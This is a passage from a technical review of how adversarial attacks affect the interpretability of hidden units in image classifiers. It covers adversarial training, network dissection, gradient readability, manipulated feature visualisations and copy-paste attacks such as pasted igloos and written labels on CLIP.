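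An attack therefore changes far more than the last step of the calculation, which also makes adversarial images detectable. Dong and colleagues' Gaussian detector flags representations that are improbable for the class the network has chosen. Against an attack not designed to evade it, the detector had an AUC of 0.817 for AlexNet, 0.847 for VGG-16 and 0.926 for ResNet-18.

### Training units to ignore the disguise

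Dong and colleagues then tried to make the units respond to what the picture shows. They continued training each network on real and adversarial images together, with a loss of

$$\alpha\, L(x,y) + (1-\alpha)\, L(x',y) + \beta\,\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2^2 .$$

The first two terms reward correct answers on the real image and the adversarial one. The third, the consistency loss, penalises any difference between their representations in the last convolutional layer. The reasoning is that training on correct labels alone still allows the hidden units to change, as long as later layers correct for the change. The experiments used $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, with adversarial training images generated by ten steps of a targeted version of FGSM.

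After this training, the real and adversarial images that most strongly activated a unit usually showed similar things. CS1 stayed high and CS2 low even for the units with the highest LC. The table gives the other results before and after training.

| | AlexNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | 1.07 → 0.98 | 1.26 → 0.99 | 1.34 → 0.98 |
| $r_2$ | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.73 → 0.92 | 0.76 → 0.87 |
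| Clean accuracy | 54.53% → 49.89% | 68.20% → 62.81% | 66.38% → 64.24% |
| Accuracy on the 500,000 adversarial images | 0.32% → 41.37% | 0.32% → 45.7% | 0.02% → 46.42% |
| Accuracy under FGSM at 5/255 | 0.41% → 3.84% | 1.95% → 10.17% | 0.59% → 3.63% |

Clean accuracy fell by between 2.1 and 5.4 percentage points. Dong and colleagues describe the drop as 1% to 4%, but that refers to top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

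The last two rows raise a more serious problem. Dong and colleagues had made the 500,000 images against the original networks, so the images were only a transfer attack on the retrained ones. When they attacked the retrained VGG-16 directly, with a single step of FGSM at 5/255, it classified only 10.17% of images correctly. The retrained AlexNet and ResNet-18 each classified less than 4% correctly. PGD would probably have reduced accuracy to almost zero.

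The units did improve on the test images, but those images were a weak attack on the new networks. If one step of FGSM can still change the answer on nine images in ten, it very likely changes the hidden units' activations too, and the bird unit might go back to following the label. Dong and colleagues also did not run the same training without the consistency loss, so it is unclear how much that loss added to ordinary adversarial training.

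They suggested using the retrained networks to trace mistakes to particular units. They removed each unit's activation in turn and measured how much the output changed. In one example, the network labelled an adversarial image of a bulbul, a kind of songbird, "moving van". The most influential units included one that responded to birds, so a person who saw them could tell that something was wrong with the label. The check works only if the attack leaves the bird unit active, and an attacker who knew about it could try to suppress that unit.

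Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison in a shorter paper with the same title, using network dissection and a version of the training based on one-step FGSM. The table shows the share of units in the last convolutional layer that matched an object or a texture in Broden, first on real images and then on adversarial ones.

| Network | Objects, real | Objects, adversarial | Textures, real | Textures, adversarial |
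|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 17.2% | 10.2% | 13.3% | 12.1% |
| AlexNet, retrained | 16.4% | 11.3% | 20.7% | 18.8% |
| VGG-16 | 34.6% | 6.4% | 11.9% | 2.9% |
| VGG-16, retrained | 30.9% | 17.4% | 18.0% | 14.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 33.8% | 6.1% | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| ResNet-18, retrained | 33.8% | 6.8% | 21.3% | 15.0% |

In the ordinary VGG-16, more than four fifths of the object units lost their match under attack. Retraining helped these units, but it made almost no difference to object units in ResNet-18, where most of the gain was in texture units. Retraining also reduced clean accuracy more this time, by 5.6 points in VGG-16, 10.7 in AlexNet and 12.3 in ResNet-18.

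### Which units an attack changes

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, approached the matter from the other side. Instead of asking whether named units survive an attack, they asked whether the units that an attack changes most are the ones with good names. They made adversarial versions of the Broden images with untargeted PGD against ResNet-152, and measured the sensitivity of unit $k$ as

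$$v(k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|M_k(x) - M_k(x')\|_2\,\right],$$

the average change in the region that the unit marks. They then took the most sensitive units in a layer, from the top 10 to the top 100, and compared their IoU scores with those of randomly chosen groups of the same size.

In most comparisons, the sensitive units scored higher than chance would explain ($p < 0.05$). The link between sensitivity and score was stronger in deeper layers, where more units match objects and parts.

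When Xu and colleagues disguised a table lamp as a couch, a unit for lamps responded less and a unit for sofas responded more. When they disguised an airliner as a seashore, a unit for aeroplanes responded less and one for beaches responded more. The response of a unit for the colour blue hardly changed, which makes sense, since both the sky behind an airliner and the sea are blue.

Bau and colleagues (2020) found the same thing when they used the Carlini-Wagner attack to make a network classify a picture of a ski resort as a bedroom. Activations fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in the units for beds, people's heads and sofas in parts of the picture that contained none of these. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those that mattered most for recognising the original and target classes.

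Xu and colleagues' result may have a simple explanation. In the scene-recognition network, the units with the clearest names were also important to the most classes. An attack has to change the activations that decide the label, so it will tend to change units that are both influential and easy to name, even if having a clear name does not itself make a unit fragile.

Xu and colleagues also switched off the ten most sensitive interpretable units in the last convolutional layer. Clean accuracy fell from 78.2% to 75.9%, but accuracy under ten-step PGD rose from 41.7% to 60.1%. Switching off ten random units did not help. These results support the claim that the sensitive units account for much of the attack's effect. They are poor evidence for a defence, however, because with 100 steps the altered network's accuracy was down to 33.6% and still falling.

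### Wrong names, or names with limits

Xu, Bau and their colleagues observed behaviour similar to that seen by Dong and colleagues but drew a different conclusion. Dong and colleagues argue that a unit is not a bird detector if it responds to an adversarially altered image of a sofa but not to one of a bird. Bau and colleagues still call units detectors and use those labels to explain how the attack works: it stops the snow detector from responding to snow and makes the bed detector activate.

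The 2019 paper by Dong and colleagues gives a definition that makes the disagreement easier to see. It measures the consistency of unit $n$ with concept $c$ as

$$\Pr\left(x \text{ contains } c \mid x \text{ activates } n\right).$$

This probability is defined only for a specified source of images. It may be high for photographs like those in ImageNet and close to zero for adversarial images. A statement such as "unit 147 responds to bird heads" omits the source, and most of the dispute is about which source to assume.

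Dong and colleagues also make a factual claim, that object-like units respond to whatever favours certain output classes. The aeroplane unit is evidence against a simple version of this claim, because its network had no aeroplane class, though the unit may have learned features that aeroplanes share with airfields and runways. The texture units are also hard to explain this way, because in VGG-16 they stopped matching their concepts under attack about as often as the object units did, even though a texture is not tied to any one label.

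A unit's response can also change without matching the new label. *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes a unit that was active for both the original and the attacked version of a picture, but responded most to an instrument panel in the original and to a window in the attacked version.

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they name cells by what they respond to. Cells in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage in the monkey visual system, respond strongly to particular categories such as faces or hands. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) attacked such cells through a substitute network. They recorded from electrodes in a monkey's brain, fitted the network to predict the responses,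 used PGD on it to alter images, and showed those images to the monkey. They kept refitting the network to new recordings over six days.

For each of 17 recording sites, researchers took pictures from the category that the site responded to least and altered them to raise its response. An average L2 perturbation of 4.0 was enough to match the site's response to its preferred category. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, a perturbation of that size changes each colour value by less than three brightness steps. With a perturbation of 10, the sites fired at an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their preferred categories, and the altered pictures usually still didn't look like those categories.

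These sites were about ten times less sensitive than the units of a standard ResNet-50, though slightly more sensitive than those of networks with adversarial training. If a unit's name is wrong whenever a small perturbation triggers the wrong response, then "face cell" is wrong too. Most people would find that standard too strict, since the name has helped to explain a great deal about how monkeys recognise things. Guo and colleagues, however, take their results to show that terms like "object detector" are not enough to describe what these cells do.

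It is more defensible to say that the names given to hidden units hold only for natural images, where misses and false alarms are few enough. The names can therefore help explain why a network confuses ski resorts with mountain villages, but they cannot be used to catch an attacker, who chooses the images and need not choose natural ones.

That limit also applies to the naming process. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) altered the images used to name a network's units without changing the network. They used PGD to lower a chosen unit's activation wherever its current concept appeared and raise it wherever another concept did. Altering 2,532 of Broden's 63,296 images by at most 3/255 changed the name of one VGG-16 unit from "bus" to "bed".

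An attack with a perturbation budget of 4/255 that altered fewer than 10% of the images could change the names of 96% of the units tested in VGG-16's last convolutional layer. Names for objects, parts, scenes and materials were easier to change than names for colours and textures. The count includes any change of name, even to a closely related one, so it overstates how often the new name was absurd. Still, an auditor who accepts test images from the company under audit could end up with a list of names chosen by the company.

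Random noise can also change the names given to units. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, about five brightness steps, changed 6% of the names that network dissection gave in that layer. It also changed 29% of the descriptions from MILAN, a method that writes a phrase describing the images that activate each unit most.

Newer methods check a unit's name more thoroughly after proposing it. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) repeats the naming on 100 random resamplings of the test images to see how much the result depends on which images were included. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) generates images from the proposed name and counts how often they activate the unit above the level that only 1% of ordinary images reach. This second test would expose a unit like the one named for monarchs, which doesn't respond to many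 monarch butterflies.

*LINE* (2026) tests the opposite case by editing the named object out of a photograph and leaving the rest of the scene. In a ResNet-50, removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the matching unit's activation to nearly zero. This is good evidence that the volcano unit was responding to the volcano and not to the landscape around it, at least in a realistic picture. It does not test whether a perturbation could suppress the unit while leaving the volcano in place.

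## Whether adversarial training makes hidden units easier to interpret

The names people give to hidden units often stop being accurate on adversarial inputs, which raises the question of whether they are more accurate in robust networks. Dong and colleagues added a consistency loss to encourage this, but ordinary adversarial training also changes hidden units, even though its loss has no term for them. Researchers often describe robust networks as more interpretable. They may mean that the network's input gradients look meaningful to a person, that someone can turn a whole representation back into a recognisable picture, or that each hidden unit stands for a single concept. The evidence is good for gradients, fairly good for representations and limited for single units.

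### Gradients that people can read

An input gradient has one slope for each colour value in the input image, so it can also be displayed as an image. In a standard network it usually looks like noise. Tsipras and colleagues noticed in 2018 that the gradients of robust networks highlight features that people recognise. Kaur and colleagues later named these "perceptually aligned gradients" and also found them in networks with randomised smoothing, so adversarial training is not the only way to produce them.

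Whether a gradient looks meaningful is a matter of judgement. A common test is to run a targeted attack with an epsilon so large that the changes are easy to see. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) applies this test to a standard and a robust version of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The attack adds visible features of the target class on the robust version but not on the standard one.

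*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) attributes the effect to the directions in which a network is robust. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and realistic images occupy only a thin, curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible images. A small step along this surface gives another realistic image, while a step at right angles to it adds something that no realistic image contains.

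Suppose that $u$ is a small amount of random noise and $u_{\text{off}}$ is the part of it at right angles to the surface. Srinivas and colleagues measure how much of a network's sensitivity is to this part:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\right]}.$$

For very small noise, the change in $f$ is the inner product of the noise with the gradient $g$, so the ratio becomes

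$$\rho = \frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}.$$

If the gradient's component along the surface has length 4 and its component at right angles to the surface has length 3, $\rho$ is 9/25, or 0.36. A network whose output barely changes when an image moves off the surface has a $\rho$ near 0, so its gradient lies almost entirely along the surface. Following such a gradient changes one realistic image into another, which would explain why people can interpret the gradient.

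Robust training does not distinguish between the two kinds of direction, so it is not obvious why it should lower $\rho$. Srinivas and colleagues consider a simple form of it that adds a penalty $\lambda\|g\|^2$ to the loss. The penalty splits into two parts:

$$\lambda\|g\|^2 = \lambda\|g_{\text{on}}\|^2 + \lambda\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2.$$

To tell classes apart, a network must respond to some changes along the surface on which realistic images lie. But it can become less sensitive to changes that move an image off this surface without misclassifying any realistic image. Adversarial training should therefore remove the off-surface sensitivity first.

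Experiments on CIFAR-10 by Srinivas and colleagues fit this account. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and then trained ResNet-18s to various levels of robustness. The standard networks were more sensitive to noise off the surface than along it. As robustness increased, sensitivity off the surface fell steadily, while sensitivity along it hardly changed. At still higher levels of robustness, sensitivity along the surface fell too, and so did accuracy.

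Srinivas and colleagues estimated how meaningful the gradients were by comparing each one with the direction in which a diffusion model would change the image to make it more probable. The similarity peaked at intermediate robustness and then declined, so more robust networks do not always have more readable gradients.

Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge gaps in this explanation. They have no rigorous proof that robust training produces this pattern, and the diffusion model is a stand-in for an ideal classifier that nobody has. They also expect readable gradients to highlight only the parts of an image that bear on the label. In a version of MNIST with an added letter "A" unrelated to the label, a robust network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit. With many varied classes, however, even the background may help identify the class, so a perfect classifier's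 gradient could highlight the entire image.

### Training for readable gradients

If robustness produces readable gradients, training a network to have readable gradients might make it robust. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) noted that nobody had yet shown this for classifiers with more than two classes. Ganz and colleagues tested it by training only on unaltered images, with an extra term that compares the gradient of each class's score with a target gradient $g(x,c)$:

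$$L(x,y) + \lambda\sum_{c}\left[1-\cos\left(\nabla_x f(x)_c,\; g(x,c)\right)\right].$$

They tried several sources for the target gradients. The simplest is the direction from the image towards one arbitrary training image of class $c$. The most elaborate uses a diffusion model to find the direction that makes the image more probable as a member of class $c$, then subtracts the direction that makes it more probable in general. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack.

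| Training | Clean accuracy | L2, 0.5 | L-infinity, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradients towards one picture per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Training for readable gradients clearly adds robustness. Ganz and colleagues call the result comparable to adversarial training, which is fair for L2 but generous for L-infinity, where the gap is almost 14 points. Their L-infinity baseline also seems weak. The ResNet-18 that Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with PGD reached about 50% robust accuracy at the same budget, and evaluating with AutoAttack instead of PGD usually lowers accuracy by only a few points.

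The new method did beat adversarial training on a vision transformer trained from scratch, with an L2 robust accuracy of 61.02% against 42.99%. It also did better on STL, which has only 5,000 training images, with 65.96% against 46.33%. Adversarial training does badly when data are scarce, and the diffusion model may help in much the same way as the generated training images that Wu and colleagues used.

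Surprisingly, gradients pointing towards a single arbitrary picture gave 46.63%. Much of the benefit may come from making the gradients consistent from one image to the next, whether or not a person would find them informative. Readable gradients do not guarantee robustness either, since the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence had them but very little robustness.

### Turning representations back into pictures

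A gradient describes how the network responds to small changes around one image. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, asked what a whole representation preserves. They used the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50, which reduces about 150,000 colour values to 2,048 activations. Many different images must therefore share almost the same activations, and the question is whether those images look alike.

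To find out, they took a source image $x_1$ and a target image $x_2$ and changed the source until its representation matched the target's:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\phi(x_1+\delta)-\phi(x_2)\|_2 .$$

Ordinary gradient descent altered a source image until its representation nearly matched that of a target image, with nothing in the objective to make the result look natural. The result usually still looked like the source when the network was standard, but resembled the target when the network was robust, whatever the source. This held even when the source was random noise, or when the target came from a class that the network had never seen in training.

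Engstrom and colleagues then repeated the search with a limit on the L2 length of $\delta$. In the standard network, a short perturbation brought the image's representation close to the target's, but in the robust network this required a perturbation much longer than any used in adversarial training. The effect of training therefore extends well beyond the small region around each training image. Even when the limit was too tight for a close match, some features of the target appeared in the altered image.

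The main experiments used nine broad groups of ImageNet classes, such as dogs, birds and insects, and results on the full thousand classes were nearly identical. Engstrom and colleagues measured the distances between representations but relied on examples to show that the pictures were recognisable.

Feather and colleagues later tested this kind of picture on people. Their "model metamers" are synthetic inputs that produce the same activations as a real input at a chosen layer. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises the visual experiments, in which people sorted metamers from more than a dozen architectures into 16 classes. People often identified metamers from early layers but were close to chance on those from deep layers. Adversarial training improved recognition more than any other change, though no network fully matched human perception.

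*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that other networks, like people, fail to recognise these images, which suggests that each network ignores differences that matter to people and other networks. Adversarial training appears to remove many of these quirks. It is reasonable to conclude that robust representations keep more of what people see, but calling them "invertible" is too strong if people still cannot identify some of the resulting images.

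### Robust networks and people still disagree

A network could preserve what people see in an image and still categorize it differently than they do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues looked for images on which robust networks disagree, then asked people which network was right. They used four ImageNet networks, each adversarially trained at 4/255: ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L.

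For each pair of networks, they chose two classes $A$ and $B$ and searched for an image that minimises

$$-\log p_1(A \mid x) - \log p_2(B \mid x),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two networks' probabilities. Both terms are small only if one network is confident of $A$ and the other of $B$. The search adjusted the inputs to BigGAN, an image generator, instead of the pixels, so the results contained object-like forms instead of static. It needed no gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it.

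With eight classes, there are 56 ways to assign two different classes to a pair of networks. There were six pairs of networks and three images for each assignment, giving 1,008 images in total. Ten of the sixty participants judged each image, choosing between $A$ and $B$ and rating their confidence. The table shows how often each predictor matched an individual person's choice, where guessing would give 50%.

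| Predictor | Agreement with individual people |
|---|---|
| Each of the four networks, on images made to target it | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The same networks, on images made to target the others | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks from RobustBench, all images | 60.7% to 73.2%, average 67.3% |
| Another single person, all images | 81.3% on average |
| The majority of the other people who judged the image | About 85% to 87% |

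The experiment's design accounts for much of what looks like the most damaging result, the figures near 50%. The two targeted networks gave opposite answers on every image, so each person's choice agreed with exactly one of them, and the average over the four networks had to be about 50%. One network could still have done much better than the rest. In a simulation where one network's probabilities generated the human choices, that network scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. In the real data, no network stood out, even on images that all ten people classified the same way.

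The 17 other networks are better evidence of a general mismatch, because nobody had designed the images to mislead them. These networks agreed with people 14 percentage points less often than people agreed with one another. Networks with higher accuracy under PGD did not agree with people significantly more often. The images are still a hard sample, chosen because some robust networks disagreed about them, so 67.3% is not an estimate for ordinary photographs.

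The study also did not compare robust networks with standard ones, so it does not show that adversarial training fails to help. In earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Golan and colleagues (2020) compared standard and robust networks in the same way, and people's judgements tended to agree with the robust network. Adversarial training probably brings networks closer to human judgement. But it constrains the label only within a small distance of the training images, and Reznik and colleagues did not keep their images within that distance of any photograph.

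### Units in robust networks

Engstrom and colleagues also made pictures of single units. They started from a photograph or random noise and used gradient ascent to increase one activation:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \phi(x_0+\delta)_i .$$

Searching for an image that strongly activates a hidden unit in a standard network usually produces images that mean nothing to people. Researchers therefore add constraints, such as shifting and rotating the image during the search or penalising noisy pixels. These constraints improve the images but make it hard to tell how much of what they show comes from the network.

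On the robust network, plain gradient ascent produced recognisable patterns. For a given unit, it produced the same pattern from different starting images, and that pattern also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most. Stopping the ascent early added a feature, such as stripes or red limbs, to an otherwise unchanged photograph. These examples show that a robust network's units are easier to visualise, but not how many concepts each unit responds to.

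In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) studied units more systematically by running network dissection on more than 10,000 channels from standard and robust versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. They found fewer object detectors in the robust networks, whereas one might expect more if adversarial training produced units for human concepts. In GoogLeNet, the number of units matching objects fell by 20% and parts by 26%, while the number matching colours rose by 102% and textures by 34%.

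Even the remaining object units tended to match simpler things. The robust AlexNet had 30 fewer units for dogs and 13 fewer for cats, but 40 more for sky. Dong and colleagues' retrained networks had also gained texture units. The robust networks may have lost some object units because they recognise objects less well, since the robust ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images was 57.90%, compared with 76.13% for the standard one.

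The shift may not come from robustness itself. Chen and colleagues also examined a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained on pictures with scrambled textures, without any adversarial images. It too had more colour and texture units and fewer object units than the standard network.

Chen and colleagues counted the concepts that each unit matched with an IoU of at least 0.01, to test whether units in the robust network represented fewer concepts. Those units matched 22.43 concepts on average, 14% fewer than the 26.07 in the standard network but still far more than one. The 0.01 threshold is a quarter of the one normally used to name a unit, so both counts include many weak matches.

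A unit's name can also be a poor guide to what the unit contributes. The robust networks had more texture units than the standard ones, yet they relied more on shape. When shown pictures that combined the outline of one object with the texture of another, robust networks chose the shape in 67% of the cases where they picked either the shape or the texture, compared with 25% for standard networks.

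Chen and colleagues switched off one unit at a time and counted how many answers changed. In the standard AlexNet, texture units affected almost twice as many texture-based answers as shape-based ones, but in the robust AlexNet they affected about equal numbers of each. A "texture" unit in a robust network apparently detects simple patterns that the network uses to recognise shapes as well as textures.

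### What people can predict about a unit

A more direct test than network dissection is to show people examples of what activates a unit and check whether they can predict its response to a new image. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) applied this test to nine networks, including a standard and a robust ResNet-50.

Zimmermann and colleagues picked 84 units at random from each network and had 30 people judge each unit. A participant saw nine images that strongly activated the unit and nine at the opposite extreme, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. The 18 example images were either natural photographs or synthetic pictures made by gradient ascent. Guessing would score 50%.

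With synthetic pictures, people did substantially better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the standard one. They also did significantly better on it than on every other network tested this way except GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine. This supports Engstrom and colleagues' claim that gradient ascent works better on robust networks.

With natural photographs, people scored about 80% on all nine networks, and most differences between networks were not significant. Photographs were far more helpful than synthetic pictures, even for the robust network. If adversarial training had made the units much simpler, people should have predicted them better from photographs too. Its main effect was more likely to improve the synthetic pictures.

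The test was also easy, because the two new photographs came from the extremes of the unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues ran a slightly harder version, using photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation, on the standard ResNet-50 and on one trained on a much larger collection of images and captions. Scores with natural examples fell sharply, and scores with synthetic ones fell almost to chance. The researchers did not run the harder version on the robust network, so its advantage may not extend beyond the most extreme images.

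The human evidence on single units in robust networks therefore comes from 84 units in one network. A more recent study, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), analysed 13,400 responses about six vision transformers from people asked to predict where in a new image a feature would be active and to describe what the feature represents. Two of the models were ordinary supervised networks and four were general-purpose models such as CLIP and DINOv3, so the results provide little evidence about adversarial training.

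Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, score whether the images that most activate a unit fall into separate groups with different meanings. In a pretrained ResNet-50, they found that units in later layers mixed concepts more than those in earlier layers. Applying the score to standard and robust versions of the same network would directly test the claim about single concepts.

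### Does a clear picture show what a unit computes?

A picture made by gradient ascent is an input that activates a unit strongly. It need not show what makes the unit respond to photographs, though people tend to read it that way. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks in which these pictures are unrelated to how the units respond to photographs.

One circuit built by Geirhos and colleagues contains a unit that responds to feathers, another that responds to doughnuts, and a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic pictures. The circuit outputs the feather unit's activation for photographs and the doughnut unit's for synthetic pictures. Visualising the output therefore produces a picture of a doughnut, although the output tracks feathers in every photograph that the classifier identifies correctly. Geirhos and colleagues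 used such circuits to change the visualisations for the whole final layer of Inception-V1, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

The deception requires someone to alter the network, but Geirhos and colleagues found a similar mismatch in an ordinary Inception-V1. Each output unit has a known class, so they could compare the activations that a picture of the unit caused in earlier layers with those caused by photographs of its class. Through the first two thirds of the network, the activations for a picture of the "cat" unit were about as similar to those for photographs of cats as the activations for photographs of unrelated classes were, and the similarity rose only in the last third. The network therefore processed the picture largely differently from photographs of cats before reaching the same output.

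Geirhos and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason for caution. They proved that, for a general neural network, knowing which inputs activate a unit most and least does not guarantee a better prediction of its activation on other inputs than guessing the midpoint between its highest and lowest activations. For example, two units could have the same most-activating picture even though one responds only to near copies of it and the other responds to half of all photographs.

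The guarantee is stronger if a unit's activation has a known and sufficiently low limit on how quickly it can change. The two extremes then at least determine whether a new image's activation is nearer the top or the bottom of the range. Adversarial training pushes networks towards slower changes in activation, which gives some reason to trust pictures from robust networks more. But it controls the loss near training images and sets no such limit for every hidden unit over all possible images.

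Engstrom and colleagues' check against photographs also helps, since a doughnut picture would not match a unit whose top photographs all show feathers. But it covers only a unit's highest activations, where Zimmermann and colleagues found people's predictions most accurate. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using these pictures to form ideas about a unit, then testing them by other means. Their comparison of activations could be such a test for robust networks. If the picture of a robust network's "cat" unit activated the same middle-layer units as photographs of cats, that would be much better evidence than its resemblance to a cat.

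## Building adversarial images from knowledge of hidden units

An accurate account of a hidden unit should predict a network's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Suppose some units support the label "great white shark" but also respond to the stitching on a baseball. Pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale should then make the network more likely to label the photograph "great white shark". Carter, Armstrong and colleagues tried this in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), and the label changed as predicted.

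Researchers call this a copy-paste attack. The pasted object is as visible as an adversarial patch, but it is an ordinary picture that someone chose by studying the network. The usual procedure is:

1. Pick a class and find the units that contribute most to its score.
2. Describe what each of these units responds to.
3. Look for a concept that does not belong, such as igloos in a unit that supports "clean room".
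4. Insert that concept into an image of another class.
5. Measure how often the label changes to the predicted one, and compare the result with a control, such as a patch of random noise.

The prediction is easiest to calculate in the last hidden layer, where each logit is a weighted sum of activations. Let $w_{kc}$ be the weight from unit $k$ to class $c$. If the inserted object raises the unit's activation by $\Delta\phi_k$, the logit of the target class $t$ gains on that of the original class $y$ by

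$$(w_{kt} - w_{ky})\,\Delta\phi_k .$$

If the unit has a weight of 0.3 for "clean room" and −0.1 for "corridor", raising its activation by 5 narrows the gap between the two class scores by 2. The real change may differ, because the object also affects every other unit.

### Baseballs, igloos and written words

Carter and colleagues studied combinations of units in InceptionV1 by building an activation atlas. They ran a million ImageNet images through the network and recorded the activations of one layer at one random position in each. They then arranged these lists of activations on a flat map, with similar ones close together, and divided the map into a grid. For each cell, they averaged the activations and used gradient ascent to make a picture of the average.

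They also estimated how much each list of activations $h$ supported each class:

$$h \cdot \nabla_h f(x)_c .$$

One method multiplies each activation by the slope of the class's logit and adds up the results. Comparing the values for two similar classes shows what separates them. For "scuba diver" and "snorkel", one difference was a round, shiny, metallic shape that also strongly supported "steam locomotive". The network seemed to be using the same features for air tanks and locomotives.

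For each of three pairs of classes, the researchers tested ten patches on 1,000 training images. The patches changed the label to the target class in about two in five images, or one in two when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each image. A small baseball patch changed the label from whale to shark, but a large one made the network label the image "baseball". Carter and colleagues picked the pairs and patches by hand and tested only one network. They also say that many comparisons reveal no such weakness, and that optimised adversarial patches work much more reliably.

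Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described single units more precisely than network dissection, which gives each unit one concept. They allowed formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Their search added one concept at a time and kept the ten best formulas at each step. In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, formulas of up to ten concepts raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. One unit that network dissection had named "bullring" responded to many kinds of sports field.

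Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 31% responded to some unrelated concepts. Such units are useful for finding copy-paste attacks. A unit that strongly supported "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the label to "clean room". Another unit supported "swimming hole" and responded to water that was not blue. Making the water blue changed the label to "grotto".

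These examples are hand-picked, and Mu and Andreas give no overall success rate. When they varied the size and position of the pasted pictures, the igloo attack worked quite reliably, but an attack that changed the label from "street" to "fire escape" worked less reliably. Very small pictures didn't change the original label. This fits the formula, because the network averages each unit's activation over the whole image before computing the scores, and a small object raises that average only slightly.

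Written words can have the same effect. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions. They found units that respond to an idea in several forms, including one that responds to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. OpenAI's summary of the work, *multimodal neurons*, describes another that responds to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs. Adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. Handwritten labels often worked too, so this attack needs only pen and paper.

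It is less clear that CLIP fails to recognise the object. CLIP classifies an image by choosing the best-fitting caption from a fixed list. If an apple has a label reading "iPod", both "apple" and "iPod" describe something in the picture, but CLIP can choose only one. "iPod" is still the wrong answer if the task is to identify the object, but CLIP's hidden units may represent the apple correctly, and the error may come from how CLIP weighs the apple against the label.

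### What a successful prediction proves

A successful copy-paste attack proves that adding the object changes the label. If a noise patch of the same size has no such effect, the label did not change merely because the object covered something important. The attack does not prove that the unit used to choose the object caused the change, since the object also affects many other units.

Making the water in the swimming hole blue also changed the answers of several other networks, whose units Mu and Andreas had not examined. They suspected the networks had all learned the same bias from their training photographs. The result is therefore good evidence of a bias but weaker evidence about one unit in ResNet-18. The igloo did not fool the other networks, so its effect must depend on something particular to that ResNet-18, though not necessarily on the unit they had identified.

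A more direct test would be to paste in the igloo while holding the unit's activation at its original value. If the label no longer changed, the unit would be necessary for the error. If the label still changed, the unit might be irrelevant, or other units might carry the same information. The second possibility is a problem in CLIP. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) reports that many units encode the same concept and compensate when one of them is removed.

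A description that makes a correct prediction may also be incomplete. A unit that responds to igloos might respond to any pale dome, so a white tent might work just as well. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, point out that logical descriptions like those of Mu and Andreas cover only a unit's highest activations. Pasted objects may work through weaker ones.

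### Letting an image generator suggest the object

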